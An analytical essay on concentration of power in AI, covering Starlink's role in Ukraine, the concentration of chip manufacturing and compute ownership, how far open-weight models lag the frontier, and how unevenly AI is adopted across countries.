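Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the clearest case of an army depending on one private company. As Russia's invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled another satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later, Ukraine's digital minister asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for Starlink service on Twitter, and the first terminals arrived within days. Ukrainian units came to rely on Starlink to send orders, direct artillery and share live drone video. Ukraine had no communications satellites of its own, and Starlink gave it one of the world's best military networks faster than any government could have built one.

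Elon Musk could decide where SpaceX's Starlink service worked. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, so that naval drones could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, saying later that agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that in the same month he had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian offensive, and that troops lost contact with one another. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The refusal over Sevastopol is undisputed, and it meant that a businessman had vetoed a military operation by a state at war.

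The veto had limits, and Ukraine still attacked Sevastopol the following month after finding other ways to guide its naval drones. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. The contract gave SpaceX obligations to a government with far more leverage over it than Ukraine had.

SpaceX's control has also worked in Ukraine's favour. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals, and in February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government blocked every terminal in Ukraine not on an approved list. Russian units lost communications along the front. Ukraine recaptured about 200 square kilometres within days, according to AFP's analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Other factors may have contributed to these gains. Few arms suppliers have been able to affect both sides of a battle so quickly.

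SpaceX operates the Starlink network every day and can change the service for each terminal. A conventional arms company has no such control over its weapons after delivery, and neither did Anthropic over the copies of Claude that the Pentagon used. A second network would reduce SpaceX's power, but the nearest rival, Eutelsat's OneWeb, has less than a tenth as many satellites, and the European Union does not expect its own system, IRIS², to be fully working before about 2030. Because SpaceX needs launch licences and contracts from the US government, other countries that rely on Starlink also depend on that government's decisions.

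## Who controls the computing power behind advanced AI?

AI chips are mostly made and owned by different companies, and many of the owners rent their chips to others. One Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all of the leading chips. Five American companies own about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The five largest AI developers, some of which own almost no chips, were probably using less than half of the world total at the end of 2025.

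### Making the chips

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has no chip factories. It relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML to print circuits onto silicon.

ASML is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Three economists at the Bank for International Settlements describe ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix as sitting at chokepoints, stages of production where buyers have few or no other suppliers (summarised in Hindustan Times, *The small club of AI giants*, 2026). The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of their own, but it had not yet produced a working chip.

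TSMC's share of the global foundry market rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025 (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026) and reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung came second that quarter with 5.9 per cent, and China's SMIC third with 5.4 per cent (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Those shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,350, which means the market is as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal-sized foundries.

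These are shares of revenue, so TSMC's higher prices account for some of the increase. They also include simple chips for cars and household appliances, which many foundries can make, so they understate TSMC's position in AI chips. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC, which Wei runs, has become more open about its bargaining power over customers. But TSMC also depends on those customers, as high-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68 per cent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

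Nvidia's lead looks less secure than TSMC's or ASML's. The research organisation Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the rated capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two thirds of a world total of roughly 20 million. Stanford University's AI Index puts the share at over 60 per cent (Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*).

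Google is Nvidia's main challenger, with chips called TPUs that it designs with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter, reaching 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. But TSMC makes the TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the four leading chip designers rely on the same tight supplies of advanced circuits, memory and packaging. If customers switch from Nvidia's chips to Google's, power spreads among designers but not among manufacturers.

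China is trying to build its own supply chain, with Huawei as the leading designer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of American output, according to the Hudson Institute. Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because the second compares Huawei with all American designers, not just Nvidia.

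Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies American export controls on chipmaking equipment as China's first obstacle to producing chips at scale. These controls show that a government, rather than the company that holds a chokepoint, often decides whether to use it. ASML and Nvidia would both earn more if they could sell freely to China.

### Owning the chips

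Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks Google first, with the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, about a quarter of the world total. Its own TPUs made up nearly 4 million of that. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

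No register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers infer ownership from company accounts and other sources:

1. They estimate how many chips of each type the designers have sold, mainly from revenue and average prices.
2. They convert the chips to H100e by comparing the maximum number of 8-bit calculations each can do per second. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.
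3. They divide the chips among owners. TPUs go to Google, Amazon's own chips to Amazon and Huawei's to China, but Nvidia's have to be split among many customers.
4. They repeat the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers, then report the median and a range that covers 90 per cent of the results.

Estimating how Nvidia's sales are split among its customers requires the most judgement. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. The researchers start from financial analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21 per cent of that revenue in 2024 and Meta about 11 per cent. They check these estimates against each company's capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its capital spending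 during an AI boom. That seemed implausible, so they raised the share to about 13 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the researchers removed about 1 million double-counted H100e, roughly 5 per cent of the world total. An error of that size can change the hyperscalers' combined share by three or four percentage points, about half of the measured increase since early 2024. The finding that these five companies own most AI compute is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of how much their share has grown.

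If Google owns 25 per cent of AI computing power and the other four hyperscalers share 46 per cent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of ownership is at least about 1,150, which is equivalent to no more than nine equal-sized owners. Ownership is much less concentrated than manufacturing. It is more concentrated than the ownership of data centres in general, where hyperscalers have 48 per cent of capacity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026). The share of that capacity at other companies' own sites fell from 56 per cent in 2018 to 32 per cent.

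H100e also leaves out much of what makes a chip useful, such as its memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. These matter a lot for inference (running a finished model), especially when the model works through a long task as an agent. The Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports from Epoch AI's data that Nvidia's newest widely sold family, Blackwell, made up 50 per cent of the world's rated compute in mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its estimated capacity for this kind of work. An owner with mostly older chips therefore has less usable capacity than its H100e figure suggests. The 73 per cent is a modelled figure, and in a test with one real AI model, Blackwell's best system reached only about half its predicted speed.

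### From public laboratories to private data centres

Governments used to own many of the most powerful machines for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public information on about 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025. Each had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it began operating. Companies' share of the systems' total performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 per cent.

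In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with more than 50 times Summit's performance. The performance of leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, or about 47-fold over six years, while that of companies' leading systems grew 2.7-fold a year, or almost 390-fold. Public laboratories have far more computing power than they had in 2019, but they have fallen far behind the companies whose models they may need to test.

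Newer data show the same pattern. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and sites built for Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record. Governments outside the United States also support what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which accounted for around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. But companies appear to own most of these projects too, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

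### American and Chinese shares

Researchers disagree about China's share of world compute partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location, March 2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 75 | 15 |
| Compute delivered since 2022, by destination (Epoch AI) | 72 | about 10 |
| Compute owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 71 (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5 |

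The data behind the first row cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues think the national shares are still broadly representative, but the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Chinese figures in such data are lower bounds, because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The second row comes from customs records and includes the chips China makes itself, so it is probably the better guide to where chips are.

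On those newer figures, the HHI for countries is about 5,300, the level it would be if fewer than two equal-sized countries held all the compute. Compute is therefore much more concentrated among countries than military spending, which in 2025 was as concentrated as if it were split equally among 7.4 countries. Germany, Japan and Britain were once leading owners of supercomputers but now have only small shares of AI compute.

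Smuggling explains much of the gap between the second and third rows. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share of ownership from just over 5 per cent to about 8 or 9 per cent. If the true figure were at the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

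The researchers estimated this figure in two ways. The first method starts with court cases and news reports about chips that left legal supply chains, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, with a central guess that the authorities and journalists had found a quarter of the smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, which are fairly close, but nobody knows the true detection rate.

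Trade statistics provide some separate evidence, though not proof, that servers are being smuggled into China through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

These estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Chinese developers may therefore use considerably more compute than China holds. But rented chips are a less secure source of power, because the United States could change its rules and force the owners to end the service. Inside China, the largest sites still have far less capacity than the largest American ones. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre (Epoch AI's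 *AI data centers*).

### Using the chips

OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, but it owned very little of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using for research, training and inference. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Musk's SpaceX.

| Compute in use, December 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five (%) |
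|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10 |

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of power. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the servers and other equipment, so if OpenAI had used only H100s, it would have had about 1.3 million H100e. If it had used only the newer GB200s, which do about 2.5 times as much work for less than 1.5 times the power, it would have had about 2.3 million. The researchers assumed that OpenAI had the same mix of chips as Nvidia was selling, and got 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gave 1.64 million.

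The other figures vary in quality. Anthropic's depends largely on a memo about the company that OpenAI, a competitor, sent to investors and had reason to slant. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips are in two well-studied data centres.

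The HHI for the five is about 2,200, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized developers, so they were close to equal in size. This result doesn't depend much on the uncertain figures. If DeepMind was at the top of its interval and the rest at their medians, the HHI would be about 2,450, or 4.1 equal-sized developers.

Together the five were using about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by then were already running. In its reference case, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips go into service three months after sale, which means 16 million were running and the five had 38 per cent. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and their share was 51 per cent.

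Much of the remaining computing power probably goes to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks. Whether these belong in the same market depends on the question being asked. An advertising system doesn't compete with OpenAI's models, but its owner could usually use the same chips to train or run such a model.

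Companies that own computing power have some leverage over the AI developers that rent it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google, although Google competes with it. This dependence made Hegseth's boycott especially dangerous for Anthropic.

But owners of computing power also depend on large customers. If half of Anthropic's power use at the end of 2025 went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, Anthropic was using about 58 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. Amazon would struggle to find another customer of that size. Anthropic has also found more suppliers. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, from a competitor.

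That deal may also have changed the order in the table. By May 2026, outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

### Could two developers use most of the world's compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic had between 15 and 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and were increasing it faster than the industry as a whole. The same article gives a simple illustration of where this could lead. Suppose the two together start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share after $t$ years is

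$$20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

At the assumed growth rates, the share grows by a third each year, to 27 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two and 47 per cent after three. It passes 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent after about five. The two rates can't both last, because the share would exceed 100 per cent in less than six years.

A small change in the difference between the two rates changes the outcome a lot. World compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, so the original assumption of tripling looks slightly high.

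| Yearly growth of the two developers | Yearly growth of the world total | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 | 9.7 |

If the developers keep quadrupling their compute each year while the total grows more slowly, their share of it would reach 80 per cent in a little over three years. If their growth slows to threefold a year, that would take almost ten years. OpenAI's plans suggest some slowing. It expects its power capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. A capacity of 12 gigawatts, for example, would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

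Other companies' needs would also make it harder for two developers to reach 80 per cent of the world's compute. Google uses about half of its compute outside its cloud business, and Meta keeps nearly all of its own. Together that is more than a fifth of the world total. At current shares, even if everyone else had none, two developers could reach 80 per cent only if Google and Meta gave up some of the chips they now use themselves. Both companies earn a great deal from advertising systems that run on these chips, and both want to build leading AI models.

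Money and manufacturing also limit how fast the two developers' compute can grow. Once they had most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling their own only if the world total quadrupled too. Epoch AI calculates that, even with better chips, capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. TSMC and the memory makers would also have to expand much faster than they have so far.

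However, the two developers' share could keep rising even during a chip shortage. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent from the start of 2026 to May, and universities and small companies are likely to give up capacity first when prices rise. The two developers could then grow more slowly than they planned and still end up with a larger share of total computing power.

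## How quickly do AI capabilities spread beyond the leading developers?

A few developers use much of the world's AI compute, but their lead in capabilities is short. The best open-weight models usually match the test scores of the best publicly available closed models within two to eight months, depending on the test. Intensive use of AI has spread much less widely than the capabilities themselves, because it requires hardware and skilled people as well as a good model.

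### Measuring the lag

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to count the days between an open-weight model's release and the first day a closed model had scored as high. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level.

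The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December it was 93 days. Figures for the day of release therefore give the lag at its shortest, and they vary a lot between models. Raschka calculates 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, in December 2026.

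Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in a period, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. It found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. This is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because it compares an average over almost three years with one over five months.

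The average gap in 2026 was also 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, which seems inconsistent with a lag of four months. Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. An open-weight model can therefore count as having caught up when the best estimate of its score is still several points lower.

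If the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher, the average lag would be six months. The frontier also advances in jumps, so 8 points do not always represent the same number of months. Four months is closer to a lower bound on the lag than to a best estimate.

### Different tests, different lags

Developers can train their models on public tests or similar material, which makes the models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. According to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Artificial Analysis has rebuilt its main index so that developers cannot train on most of it.

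In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was much further behind American models on some tests than on others. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own tests, some of them private, it was about as good as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

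CAISI combined its tests with a method that psychologists use for school exams. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$, each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model tested, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had at least 12 times the odds of solving a given task. The gap varied widely between tests. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 per cent on three mathematics competitions, close to GPT-5.5, but 44 per cent on a private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent.

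CAISI is an American agency rating a Chinese competitor, so it might be tempted to choose unfavourable tests. It says it chose the tests before seeing the results, which reduces this concern.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed models and found that they lagged by 4 to 7 months. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, and AISI considers it weaker evidence because there are fewer of these tests.

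| Open-weight model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI's general index | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Tests reported by DeepSeek | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests in five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's simulated networks | almost 7 |
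| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 2 |

AISI's comparison models came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that the institute had seen. Trailing developers have found these advances harder to match. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

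In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is near the top of AISI's range, but the two estimates are based on different tests, so they do not show that the lag has grown since the summer.

### Who is in the lead?

The leading developers also overtake one another. On the scores that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate, OpenAI led with GPT-5 from August 2025. The lead then changed hands four times in less than four months, passing to Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February and OpenAI in March. By December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index that Raschka used.

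Some of these changes may be noise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it took the lead in November, but its uncertainty range ran from about 151 to 161, which includes the scores of all the models that held first place over the following five months. The top developers were probably too close for the tests to rank reliably. The frequent turnover shows that no company had a secure lead, but all the companies that held first place were American and have access to enormous amounts of compute.

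### Why followers catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread without the leaders losing their advantage. The performance $p$ of a model depends on how much money $i$ the developer invests in compute, how much compute the money buys ($f_h$) and how much performance the algorithms get out of that compute ($f_a$):

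$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

As chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, it costs less to train an AI model to a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The lower cost allows more developers to reach that level, which is known as the access effect. Developers can also get better performance from a given budget, including those with the largest budgets, which is known as the performance effect.

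Suppose a small developer spends $10 million on training and a large one spends $1 billion, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points of performance. The small developer starts with 10 points and the large one with 30. Then efficiency improves tenfold.

| Points of performance | Small developer | Large developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 | 30 | 20 |
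| After it | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| After it, if the large developer also triples its budget | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| After it, if performance cannot exceed 35 points | 20 | 35 | 15 |

If a useful capability requires 20 points, the small developer now has it, but the gap is unchanged. The third case is closer to recent history. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. The last case applies to tasks that AI can already do almost perfectly, such as reading handwritten digits, so leaders have little room to improve.

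The example also gives a lag in time. The small developer reaches the large one's original 30 points once efficiency has improved 100-fold, because its budget is 100 times smaller. If the leader has $R$ times the follower's budget and efficiency improves $g$-fold a year, the lag in years is

$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, and CAISI judged the two models to be equally capable. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed about two years to achieve a sevenfold reduction, but it took eight months.

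The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and language models may have improved faster than image classifiers. But followers probably also learn from the leaders by reading their published research, hiring their staff or copying their models' answers.

### What test scores leave out

A lag in test scores measures when a follower has a comparable model, but not how much work the follower can do with it. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, just storing one copy fills the memory of 14 Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone can download the model, but few can run it for millions of users, and as the ownership figures show, a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports rough estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grows three- to fourfold.

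People with ordinary computers have to use smaller models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. The lag is therefore longer for an individual than for a company that can rent a data centre.

Published scores also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. If a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that appears to be three months behind is really six months behind. Developers also release some models only to chosen customers or with some functions restricted. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber capabilities.

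Because of restrictions like these, the leaders' advantage is larger than it appears from what the public can use. But the restrictions can also make a weaker open-weight model more useful to an attacker than a stronger restricted one. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models without the safeguards that apply to public users. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to break into systems.

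A model doesn't have to be the best to do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack six versions of Firefox by using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop.

Finally, some followers depend on the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't easily check the figure.

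The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results in cyber tests. That seems plausible, because a follower can't copy answers that the leading models refuse to give. If so, leaders could slow some followers by restricting access, and followers would struggle to overtake them by distillation alone. But distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, because a follower can be ahead in particular fields. PYMNTS reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research.

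### Who uses AI, and how much

Until recently, open-weight models were more notable for their benchmark rankings than for their use at work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the excitement about it in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

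Most businesses still do not use AI, though the share that do is growing fast. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. The share was 55 per cent among large firms and 17 per cent among small ones, and ranged from 42 per cent in Denmark to 5 per cent in Romania. In the United States, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026.

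The results of these surveys depend on how the questions are worded. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and in late 2025 about a tenth said yes. When it asked about AI in any business function, the share rose almost at once to more than a sixth. The surveys also count a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or the whole company depends on AI.

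Microsoft estimates that about 16 per cent of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The share was about 25 per cent in the richer countries it calls the Global North and 14 per cent in the Global South, and the gap had widened slightly since the first half of the year. The United States, home to most leading developers, ranked only 24th, with 28 per cent. The United Arab Emirates came first, with 64 per cent.

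Differences in the amount of use can be much larger. In Anthropic's 2025 data, Singapore used Claude about 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, while India used it about 0.27 times as much. Per person of working age, Singapore therefore used it roughly 17 times as much as India. Claude is only one product, and many Indians may prefer free alternatives, so the difference in total AI use is probably smaller.

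### Earlier technologies arrived everywhere but were not used equally

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found a similar difference between access and use in older technologies. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018) covers 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in more than 130 countries over two centuries. For each technology in each country, they fitted a curve to the growth in the technology's use and estimated its adoption lag and intensity of use. The adoption lag is how long after its invention the technology reached the country, and a longer lag moves the curve to the right. The intensity of use is how much the country eventually used the technology relative to the size of its economy, and greater intensity moves the curve up.

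The time it took a new technology to reach a typical country fell from around a century for the spinning machinery invented in the late 18th century to less than 15 years for the personal computer. Poor countries also closed much of their gap with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies. But the gap in how much they used those technologies after adopting them widened. Comin and Mestieri attribute most of the 20th century's divergence in incomes to this difference in use.

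The same thing could happen with AI, which reached most countries with an internet connection almost immediately. However, it is too early to tell whether differences in intensity will last or only reflect a delay. Suppose AI use doubles every year in two countries, but one started two years later. While both are growing, the later country uses a quarter as much, which looks like a large difference in intensity. But if both level off at the same amount, the difference will disappear. Comin and Mestieri had decades of data for most of their technologies, whereas the data on generative AI cover only a few years.

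AI could also differ from earlier technologies because it can supply some of the skills that its users lack. A poor country that bought tractors still needed mechanics, but people can ask an AI model how to use it, and the model increasingly does the work itself. This might narrow differences in how intensively countries use the technology, although a poor country would still have to pay for computing and electricity.

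### Invention or adoption?

If intensive use matters most, the country that invents a technology may not gain the most power from it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies, which are useful throughout the economy, matter more to a country's rise than dominance of the most important new industries, which many scholars had assumed to be the cause. He thinks these technologies raise a country's productivity only after decades of adoption in many industries, and that the countries that benefit most are those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to local needs.

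In the late 19th century, Germany led the United States in the chemical industry and arguably in science. But the United States spread machine tools through more of its manufacturing, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers, and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, which Ding attributes to American businesses adopting computers more widely.

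On this argument, a four-month lead over Chinese developers matters less than how many American and Chinese factories, hospitals and offices use AI well. Open-weight models help followers because a business can often get most of the benefit from a model that is a few months old. But a high adoption rate alone cannot make a country a great power. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is too small to become one, no matter how many of its people use chatbots.

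Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, in which the rising power differed from its rivals in many other ways, such as the size of its domestic market. It also concerns productivity over decades, whereas a government with the best cyber model could break into a rival's networks within weeks, whether or not its own shops and hospitals had adopted AI. And if AI comes to do most AI research, the inventor might gain a great deal before anyone else has time to adopt the technology.

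AI also differs from Ding's cases in how much control suppliers keep. A factory that had bought an electric motor or a machine tool could keep using it whatever the seller's government decided. A business that uses a closed AI model over the internet loses access if the developer ends the service, so a country that adopts AI widely may become both more productive and more dependent. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but the user still needs chips to run it.

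## Do the economics of AI favour a few developers?

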